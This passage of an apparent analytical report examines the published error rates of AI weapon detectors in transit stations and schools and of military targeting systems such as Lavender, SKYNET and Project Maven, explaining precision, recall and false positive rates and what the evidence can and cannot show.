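For the weapon detector, a firearms officer from the British Transport Police posed with a machete and a handgun in different parts of the station. TfL calls these scenes both simulations and tests. Its general account of simulations suggests that the scenes could have been training data, but TfL doesn't say whether the detector was trained on them, or describe any other data it was trained on.

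The team staged these scenes when the station was closed, which was sensible for safety but made the weapons easier to detect than they would be in real use. There were no crowds to hide the weapon, and no passengers with umbrellas or phones that the software might mistake for one. Daylight would have been different, and TfL found that direct sunlight and shadows interfered with some of its other detectors. The officer presumably also held the weapons in view of the cameras, which a real attacker might do only at the last moment.

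TfL was pleased with the results, given the poor image quality of the 20-year-old cameras. It lists six weapon alerts but also says there were no reported alerts or incidents involving weapons. The most likely explanation is that all six came from the officer's scenes, since TfL's figures include simulations, but TfL doesn't confirm this.

If so, the detector raised no false alarms in a year of ordinary traffic, which would be impressive compared with some commercial weapon detectors. But a detector that hardly ever reacts to anything would produce the same result. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many times the officer carried a weapon past a camera and how often the software detected it, and TfL gives neither number. Even a perfect score in those scenes would measure recall only for one trained officer in an empty station. Because no weapons incident was reported, the trial couldn't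 measure recall on real weapons.

### Two readings of 44,000 alerts

The system generated over 44,000 alerts during the trial. About 25,000 were mainly for analysis, and the system acknowledged them automatically. The other 19,000 went to supervisors, who could mark each one as valid and needing action, valid but needing no action, or invalid. TfL reports that staff acknowledged over 60 per cent of the alerts and marked only 1 per cent as invalid.

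On a favourable reading, the software was almost always right. TfL also says that the alerts led to over 300 extra announcements asking passengers to stand back from the platform edge, and that staff responded when people went onto the track or into other areas closed to the public.

But an alert was invalid only if the software had misidentified the behaviour TfL had defined. An alert about a train driver using a restricted gate for work was valid, and so was one about a discarded newspaper. TfL describes the litter detector as very accurate, but switched it off because its alerts annoyed staff. A low share of invalid alerts therefore doesn't mean most alerts were useful.

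Staff also did not assess all of the alerts. The figure of over 60 per cent can only refer to the 19,000 alerts that supervisors received, so they may have left up to 40 per cent of those unassessed. They acknowledged just 36 per cent of the about 4,500 alerts meant to protect people at risk of suicide or of falling from the platform. Using the system was voluntary, and some supervisors responded hours or days later, so TfL set it to acknowledge alerts automatically after one hour.

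The 1 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 644 bicycle and scooter alerts. It amounts to about 190 alerts if it covers all those the supervisors received, and fewer if it covers only those they assessed. If a third of the bicycle and scooter alerts were false, they alone would exceed that total. Staff may have ignored many of the false alerts, or marked them as valid because there really was a bicycle or scooter.

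All these figures cover only events the system flagged. TfL's team also checked recordings for incidents the system had missed but did not publish a count, so the share of real events the system detected remains unknown for every type of alert.

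## How often do weapon detectors raise false alarms on real crowds?

TfL tested its weapon detector in a single station, but two American companies sell similar software much more widely. Omnilert's product runs in more than 600 schools, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The chief technology officer of its competitor ZeroEyes told Krietzberg, host of the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, that his company operates in about 47 states. Both products look for guns in video from a building's existing security cameras, so they can't find one under a jacket or out of view.

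### From frame to alert

ZeroEyes' software runs an object detector on each camera's live video, frame by frame, on a computer at the customer's site. When the detector's confidence score for a gun is high enough, the software sends the image to an operations centre near Philadelphia or in Honolulu. A reviewer, usually a former soldier or police officer, decides whether the gun looks real. If it does, the reviewer clicks a button that alerts the customer and the local emergency call centre, and colleagues follow up by phone. Reviewers see only the flagged images, so they can reject false alarms but can't notice a gun that the software missed.

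Omnilert's software has more stages. *Omnilert Gun Detect* (Green, 2024), a talk by the company's director of AI, lists a person detector, a weapons detector, a tracker that follows each object from frame to frame, and a threat classifier. One computer costing about $1,500 is supposed to handle 55 cameras. If each camera supplied ten frames a second for ten hours, that computer would process about 20 million frames a day, and a detector that wrongly detected a gun in one frame in a million would do so about 20 times a day. Tracking helps because the software can wait until the same object has looked like a gun in several frames, but it doesn't help with an object that looks like a gun for several seconds.

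### What the companies train on

ZeroEyes says it trains on staged and composited images. It trained its first model on pictures from the web, and its technology chief told Krietzberg that the model's performance on a real security camera was "terrible". The founders then filmed themselves with guns, first in a back garden and later in schools at weekends. Schools would not let them walk around armed among students, so the company built a green-screen studio with about 100 security cameras. It films employees carrying guns there and replaces the green background with views from customers' cameras. The technology chief calls this data "organic", although the people are acting and the scenes are composites. He expects synthetic data to make the studio obsolete eventually, but it is unclear from his account whether ZeroEyes already trains on fully rendered images.

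Omnilert has given contradictory accounts of its training data. Soon after the product launched in late 2020, the company's chief executive said in Vice's *Gun detection AI is being trained with homemade active shooter videos* that the data included computer-generated shootings made with video game technology, Hollywood films, and "pajama videos" in which employees walked around their homes with real and toy guns. By 2024, Green was calling the training data "100% organic". In an undated article, *Organic AI Training Wins Everyday Over Synthetic and Hybrid Approaches*, the company says it doesn't use synthetic data generation and will never use green-screen footage.

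Omnilert used rendered and staged images at first. It may have changed its method since, but its public statements don't establish whether it discarded those images or whether its current detector still depends on them. Omnilert uses "organic" to mean raw video from security cameras in real places, and the people carrying guns in that video could still have been actors.

The company also criticises competitors for training networks on images of people pasted into offices. It argues that a pasted person never walks behind the desk or casts a shadow on it, so the network may raise a false alarm when someone picks up an object. This sales argument is plausible, but the company gives no error rates, and in Bhowmik and colleagues' baggage tests the limited variety of weapons seemed to matter more than the compositing itself.

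### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

At 7.04 pm on 20 October 2025, Omnilert's weapon detection software sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert by 7.06. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7.17, and the first patrol arrived six minutes later.

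Allen and three friends have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert, among others (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). They say that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and that police handcuffed and searched all four.

Omnilert maintained that its software had worked as intended. A spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other image problems had made it look like a gun. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education said instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified object near his hip. If so, the detector may have learned a shortcut, associating a way of holding things with guns. The available evidence doesn't show whether staged or rendered training images contributed to this shortcut.

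The inspector general also rejected complaints of racial bias, saying the software doesn't consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. This reasoning is weak, because face recognition systems can make more errors on some groups than on others without using race as an input. To test for bias, investigators would have to compare false alarm rates between groups of students, which they can't do with one incident.

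### The clarinet in Florida

In Baltimore County, the human reviewers corrected the software's mistake, but the correction didn't reach the principal. In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student in camouflage clothing who was carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. In this case, the reviewers seem to have made the mistake too. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's analysts are supposed to confirm every alert before they pass it on.

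In *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, Zalaznick writes that police received a report of a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school locked down and an officer searched classrooms. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The principal later asked parents to warn their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

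ZeroEyes' technology chief had assured Krietzberg that customers "will never receive a false positive" because people check each detection. But a reviewer sees the same ambiguous image that misled the software and has only seconds to decide, so reviewers are likely to repeat some of the software's mistakes. Two months after the lockdown, the company told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that figure doesn't include how many other objects its reviewers had mistaken for guns. Its training footage shows employees posing with guns, but it is unknown whether that made a shouldered clarinet more likely to trigger an alert.

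### The pistol at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running, but it raised no alert before he fired. The school district said he was too far from the cameras. Omnilert replied that nothing had malfunctioned. In a statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and the only one in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room.

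That camera did alert later, when police officers came in with their guns drawn. The alert shows that the software was working, but not how reliably it detects a handgun just pulled from a pocket. A wounded student has sued Omnilert and the installer. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that his lawyers cite marketing claims that the system can detect a weapon "before a shot is fired".

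If Omnilert's account is accurate, the missed pistol had nothing to do with training data, simulated or real. The miss shows why a detector's recall in a test can be far higher than the share of armed people a school would catch. If the software flagged 95 per cent of the guns its cameras could see, for example, but only 40 per cent of gunmen showed their weapon to one of those cameras before shooting, the school would get a warning in 38 per cent of attacks. Better training could raise that to 40 per cent at most. Running the software on more cameras would help more, and the district has since added it to some of the cameras that lacked it.

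### What New York counted

Error rates, as opposed to reports of individual incidents, are available only for a different technology. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes walk-through scanners. They use low-frequency sensing rather than cameras, as Ferguson notes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), so they can detect concealed objects. Their error rates therefore don't measure how often a camera mistakes a clarinet for a rifle. It is also unclear what data Evolv used to train its software, so the rates can't show how much accuracy is lost between simulation and reality.

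New York's police tested weapon scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans, they counted 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns. They published the results two months after the test ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024).

The police put the false positive rate at 4.29 per cent, which is the 118 false alarms divided by all scans. An opinion piece from Roosevelt House, a policy institute in New York, put it at 90 per cent, which is 118 divided by the roughly 130 alarms. Both calculations are correct, but the second gives the share of alarms that were false, not the false positive rate. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was about 9 per cent. At a station with 50,000 passengers a day, the police's rate would mean more than 2,000 false alarms daily.

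The fact that the scanners found no guns is harder to interpret. The scanned passengers may have had none, or the scanners may have missed some without anyone noticing, because police don't normally search people who set off no alarm. Passengers could also refuse a scan, and those with a gun had the most reason to. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police did not disclose how many refused.

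### More alarms in schools

The subway figure doesn't apply to other crowds. Evolv's scanners process 14,000 entries each morning at 27 high schools in Baltimore City (a separate school system from Baltimore County). School officials told a council committee that about 30 per cent of entries trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is roughly 4,200 alerts a morning, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next, up to the time of the hearing.

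This false positive rate is about seven times the subway's. Students probably carry more laptops and metal bottles than subway passengers do, which would be a distribution shift between two real places. The schools may also have used a more sensitive setting. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

The effect of sensitivity came up in a case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought against Evolv in November 2024 over allegedly false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner at a school in New York State missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another. Staff raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 per cent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The rate is presumably a share of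 the people scanned rather than of the alarms, since it is hard to believe that half of the alarms were for weapons.

Evolv settled the case, so no court ruled on these allegations. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about weapon detection and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

Wi-AI, a newer detector from a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, has had similar problems. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train the system but switched it off after everyday items kept triggering it, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). Training in a real school avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but it exposes students to the mistakes the system makes during training.

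### Four numbers that would give an error rate

The crisp packet and clarinet incidents show that these detectors make mistakes, but both could have happened whether the software was wrong once in a thousand alerts or almost every time. News reports are also skewed, because a false alarm usually becomes news only if the police turn up. Vendors choose their success stories too, and in Green's example of a real detection, police learn that the weapon is probably a BB gun.

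To calculate the rates, an operator needs to know how many people the system screened (N), how many triggered an alert (A), how many of those had a weapon (C), and how many armed people the system missed (M). Precision is C / A, recall is C / (C + M), and the false positive rate is (A − C) / (N − C − M).

The table shows how much of this is public.

| | Screened | Alerts | Confirmed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
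| Evolv, New York subway | 2,749 scans | About 130 | 12 knives | Unknown |
| Evolv, Baltimore City schools | 14,000 entries a day | About 4,200 a day | One BB gun in about a year | Unknown |
| Omnilert, Baltimore County schools | Unknown | "Thousands" since 2023 | Under 1% needed police | Unknown |
| ZeroEyes, all customers | Unknown | Unknown | Over 1,000 guns, real or fake | Unknown |

The number of people screened is hard to define for cameras, because one student may walk past dozens of them several times a day. Alerts per camera are easier to count. Baltimore County's schools have 9,500 cameras, according to the inspector general. If "thousands" of alerts meant 10,000 over two years, each camera would average about one alert every two years. Omnilert could fairly call that a low false alarm rate, even though more than 99 per cent of the alerts did not require the police.

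That percentage isn't quite the share of false alarms either. An alert about a toy gun or a guard's pistol doesn't require police, but the software has still detected a gun or something that looks like one. ZeroEyes counts fake guns as successes, though only some of its customers want to hear about them. Operators would therefore have to agree on whether they are counting objects that look like guns, real guns or threats, and count the software's alerts separately from those that reviewers pass on. ZeroEyes' technology chief says that the software produces most false positives when students are moving between lessons, but that reviewers normally filter these out and customers never see them.

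Missed weapons are the hardest to count. To estimate how many a checkpoint misses, guards could search a random sample of people who set off no alarm. With cameras, testers could carry replica guns through the building at random times. Like TfL's staged weapon scenes, this would measure recall only for the way testers carry weapons. Real attacks are too rare to measure recall from. When Krietzberg interviewed ZeroEyes' technology chief, no mass shooting had yet taken place in front of the company's cameras.

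## What do the wartime cases show about civilians and civilian buildings?

Armed forces rarely have to explain their errors, as a school district usually does when a detector mistakes a clarinet for a rifle. Most of what the public knows about wartime errors therefore comes from leaked slides, anonymous officers and reporters. Nobody has shown that simulated data played a part in any of the best-known cases, which involve real phone records, drone footage and a target list.

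### What makes someone a combatant

The laws of war distinguish combatants from civilians by their role and conduct. Members of a state's armed forces are combatants, except for medical and religious staff. People outside those forces are broadly civilians, and an attacker may target them only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Members of armed groups that don't wear uniforms are harder to classify. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance, treats people as targetable members of such a group only if their continuing job is to fight, so the group's accountant or recruiter remains a civilian. The US military uses a broader test, which can include members who don't fight. Lawyers applying different tests could therefore classify the same person differently even if they agree on all the facts.

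A person's status can also change within minutes. A fighter who surrenders, or is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, although his face, phone number and contacts are the same as before.

Phone records reveal even less about status than a photograph of someone with a weapon. They show when and where a person used a phone and whom they contacted, and a classifier can learn patterns such as overnight trips or frequent changes of SIM card. Suppose 100 people share one of these patterns. Five carry messages for an armed group, and the rest are drivers, traders, doctors and reporters. A classifier that receives only the pattern must give all 100 the same label, so it will be wrong about either five or 95 of them. More records of the same kind won't correct these errors. Such errors increase λ in Ben-David and colleagues' formula, because even the best available classifier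 makes them.

Buildings raise a similar problem, since an ordinary building becomes a military target mainly because of how it is used. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers who are unsure whether a school is being used for military purposes to presume that it is not. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, though many of its rules bind them as customary law.

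### Lavender and the meaning of "10 per cent"

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

By their account, the system used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they shared. It then scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the groups' military wings. The army decided how high a score put someone on the list, which contained 37,000 people at its peak.

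One officer who had worked with the data scientists objected that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when labelling the training data. The label covered employees of the Hamas-run security ministry and civil defence workers, who rescue people and fight fires. He expected Lavender to select more civilians as a result, because it would learn to treat these workers' way of communicating as a sign of membership. The officers said that the system did wrongly flag police and civil defence workers, as well as relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to one.

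The reported error rate of about 10 per cent comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff investigated a random sample of several hundred people on the list and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying data for each person.

That figure measures precision, though people sometimes mistake it for a false positive rate. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation. The false positive rate, which is their share of all residents outside the armed groups, would then be about 0.2 per cent.

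The check may also have missed the most important errors, because it measured affiliation with Hamas. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. If a fifth of the people they confirmed had civilian jobs like this, the share of civilians on the list would be 28 per cent instead of 10. The officers also said that the army sometimes broadened its definition of an operative, after which more police and civil defence workers appeared on the list. A sample from the second week can't show the error rate after such a change.

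The officers said a human reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would remove women listed by mistake, but none of the wrongly listed men.

The war itself may have caused further errors. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which suggests using frequent changes of phone or address to help identify militants. Once most of Gaza's population had fled their homes, moving often was ordinary. If Lavender used these features, this would be concept shift, but it is unclear whether it did, or whether its developers retrained it.

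The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a classifier existed, as well as about its error rate. Neither the scores nor the checked sample is public, so outsiders can't settle either question.

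US officials told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on US military AI, that Israel was "leaning in towards autonomous processes" far more than the United States had, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026). They did not think Israel had broken the laws of armed conflict. Manson also says that Israel accepted more civilian casualties per mid-ranking target than US military tradition allows. The number of civilians killed in Gaza can't be used to estimate how often Lavender was wrong, because a bomb that kills a correctly identified fighter and his neighbours involves no classification error.

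### SKYNET and its seven couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had tried a similar approach in Pakistan more than a decade earlier. Its SKYNET programme, known from leaked slides that The Intercept published in 2015, analysed the phone records of 55 million people to find al-Qaeda couriers. It classified people with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using about 80 features that included travel, calling habits and changes of SIM card.

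The NSA had only seven known couriers with which to train and test its program, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup explained in Ars Technica in February 2016. The agency trained the program on six, used a random sample of 100,000 phone users for comparison, and checked whether the program could find the seventh. At a cut-off that missed half of the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary users. When the agency added phone numbers from its intelligence reports to the training data, that rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

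At these rates, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 or 4,400 people out of 55 million. The share of flagged people who were couriers depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000 and the program found 500, about one in 200 flagged people would be a courier at the higher rate and about one in ten at the lower one.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the results would be far too optimistic if the NSA had tested the program on records it had used for training. A random forest can largely memorise its training examples, so the error rate among users outside the training data could be much higher. This would be the same problem as the leak in the border lie detector's first test.

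The estimate of recall is even weaker. Finding about half of seven couriers could mean a true recall anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 per cent. The seven may also have been unusual, since the NSA knew about them. Couriers the NSA hadn't detected may have used their phones more carefully, or not at all.

Grothoff and Porup suggested that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins disputed this in The Guardian. He argued that the NSA wanted to follow couriers to al-Qaeda's leaders, so killing the couriers would have defeated the purpose, and that the slides showed no direct link between the program's output and drone strikes. His objection seems right about the deaths, but it doesn't make the false positive rate any more reliable.

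The slides show one error. Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, received one of the highest scores, and the NSA listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militant leaders travels to the same places as their couriers and contacts some of the same people. With only seven couriers as examples, the program had little chance of learning to tell couriers from such reporters, and the phone records may not have contained the information needed to do so.

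### Project Maven's accuracy on tanks

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). The name now refers to two things that people often confuse. One is a set of computer vision models that find vehicles, people and other objects in images and video. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines many sources of data and helps staff plan strikes.

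The best-known accuracy figures are for the vision models. In February 2024, Manson reported for Bloomberg that human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

Snow changes how a tank looks but not what it is, so the loss of accuracy looks like covariate shift. The models learned from real recordings, and the earliest came from Somalia, where there would have been no snow. But snow also hides tracks and outlines, which would make tanks harder to recognise even for a model trained on winter footage. Without the analysts' own accuracy in snow, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from unfamiliar conditions and how much from poor visibility. The number of images is unknown, as it is for the Air Force's missile test.

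Manson's 2026 book gives lower figures for the first generation of Maven models. They detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). These figures became public after the 2024 figures but describe older models, so they aren't evidence that Maven got worse, or of how the models in use in 2026 perform.

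A correct detection can also contribute to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

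If Barakat is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and people misjudged who was in it. Better detection may even have made this error possible, because nobody would have noticed the vehicle without Maven.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In an article published in November 2026, Shabibi also examines whether US strikes harmed more civilians once Maven was available. The article uses records from Airwars, a British organisation that collects reports of civilian harm, in this case mostly from local Somali media and social media. Because these reports often disagree, Airwars records a minimum and a maximum number of deaths for each event. Manson dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, and Shabibi compares the two years before that with the two years after. Bot Mutiny relays the results.

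| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance because it is based on so few cases. One in seven strikes is about nine, and one in five is about 31.

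Maven was meant to find targets faster, so it might have increased the number of strikes, but several other changes might have too. In 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, US forces could then attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab. Previously, the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to review an attack beforehand. Bot Mutiny adds that the old rules required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and that lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes.

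These changes began months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the looser rules. Comparing strikes before and after Maven's arrival can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the software. Researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. He concludes only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a narrower claim than the headline might suggest.

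The death count is uncertain. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that US strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the US military admitted to two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' new minimum for just four of those years is 104, higher than its old minimum of 71 for the whole period, so it must have added cases or changed how it counts them. More journalists may also have looked for civilian victims as the campaign grew, which would raise the number of recorded deaths per strike even if the actual rate stayed the same.

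Somalia is an unlikely place to find distribution shift. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), in the version on Airwars' own site, states that the first Maven models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Terrain and clothing there should therefore have matched the training data better than elsewhere, and the very low accuracy in new terrain may not apply. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known conflicts, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. This suggests the military used Somalia partly as a testing ground.

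The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The inquiry acknowledged their deaths but found that the forces had followed standard procedures. The strike happened after Maven was introduced, but it is unknown whether the software played any part.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives a toll of at least 168 from UN and Iranian officials, with more than 100 of the dead under 12. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds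 US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports that 168 students and 14 teachers were killed. In March, an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only sources linked to the Iranian government had confirmed any toll (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*).

In this case, the category "military facility" came from a database entry that people had made years earlier. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis, which found that a wall appeared between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times, a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings.

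An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The building stayed on record as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years behind schedule.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the wall was built and the playground painted. If so, the old images probably showed signs of a school, and the problem was that nobody acted on them. Newer images would have helped only if someone had compared them with the label.

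### Stale records or too little time

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab was a fixed target on a list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes the strike to human error and faulty historical data.

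Speaking later to the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation agreed that outdated intelligence was a problem, but said that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had also relied too much on the Maven Smart System. These staff expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this, and the system evidently didn't do so in this case.

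Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that checks for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. Albergotti may therefore be right that software could have found the school, but the software Central Command was using apparently did not perform that check.

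The same officials said there was little time. The administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in minutes. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site in Minab.

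The tempo may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end, but it can't explain why the record was wrong, since the military had about seven years to act on the analyst's note. A faster tempo also means that bad records lead to more mistaken strikes each day. If 1 per cent of the entries were out of date, a force that struck ten targets a day would hit a wrongly listed one about every ten days, while a force that struck 1,000 would hit about ten a day.

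It is harder to establish whether more time would have saved the school. The officials could not say whether a review by the civilian harm team would have raised doubts. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short human review. The two explanations are compatible, because reviewers with more time will still miss the error if they trust the old label, and a fast process can work when the records are right.

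In March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that Central Command had created the target coordinates with outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News. ARY News also wrote that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that the United States had still not done so publicly. By then the full investigation had been nearly complete for months, according to the officials, but the Pentagon had not released it and seems not to have done so since.

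The claim that staff relied too much on AI rests on anonymous officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and several other outlets repeat the same Bloomberg reporting, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

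### Which cases involve distribution shift?

| Case | Category | Training or reference data | Reported error | Evidence | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in snow | Tank | Real drone and satellite images | Over 70% not identified, against about 40% overall | Army figures, via a reporter | Covariate shift and poor visibility |
| SKYNET in Pakistan | Al-Qaeda courier | Seven couriers, 100,000 random phone users | 0.18% or 0.008% of ordinary users flagged | Leaked slides | Too few examples, very low base rate |
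| Lavender in Gaza | Member of an armed wing | Known operatives and, allegedly, civil defence workers | About 10% of those flagged | Six anonymous officers, denied by the military | Labels too broad, perhaps concept shift |
| School in Minab | Military facility | Target database | School listed as a naval facility | Officials, satellite images | Outdated record |
| Barisha | Hostile vehicle | Unknown | Two civilians killed, according to a survivor | Survivor's account, a book | Cannot be classified |
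| Strikes in Somalia | Unknown | Drone footage from Somalia | No error rate | Airwars' records | Cannot be classified |

Maven in snow is the clearest case of distribution shift, but it concerns tanks, and the evidence for people is weaker. SKYNET's seven couriers probably didn't represent the couriers it was meant to find, but nobody can measure the difference. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, its main fault was in the training labels, so it would have selected civil defence workers even if nothing had changed between training and use. The designers of the simulated shooters also decided in advance what belonged to the class, but Lavender's developers applied their labels to real people.

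People classified the site of the school in Minab correctly at the time, but its use later changed, and Maven passed on the old label with the rest of the record. The error resembles concept shift because the correct label for the same site changed. However, distribution shift affects systems that learn from examples, and there is no evidence that a trained model classified the building. Training a vision model on more varied schools would not have corrected the entry, but a link between the analyst's tool and the target database might have.

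For many strikes, even the military may not have the missing facts. According to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), the US department responsible said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. Unless armed forces log which model flagged a target, what label it gave and what the reviewers changed, investigators can't trace a civilian's death to the training data, an old record or a human decision.

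## Can a system tell that it has left the conditions it was trained for?

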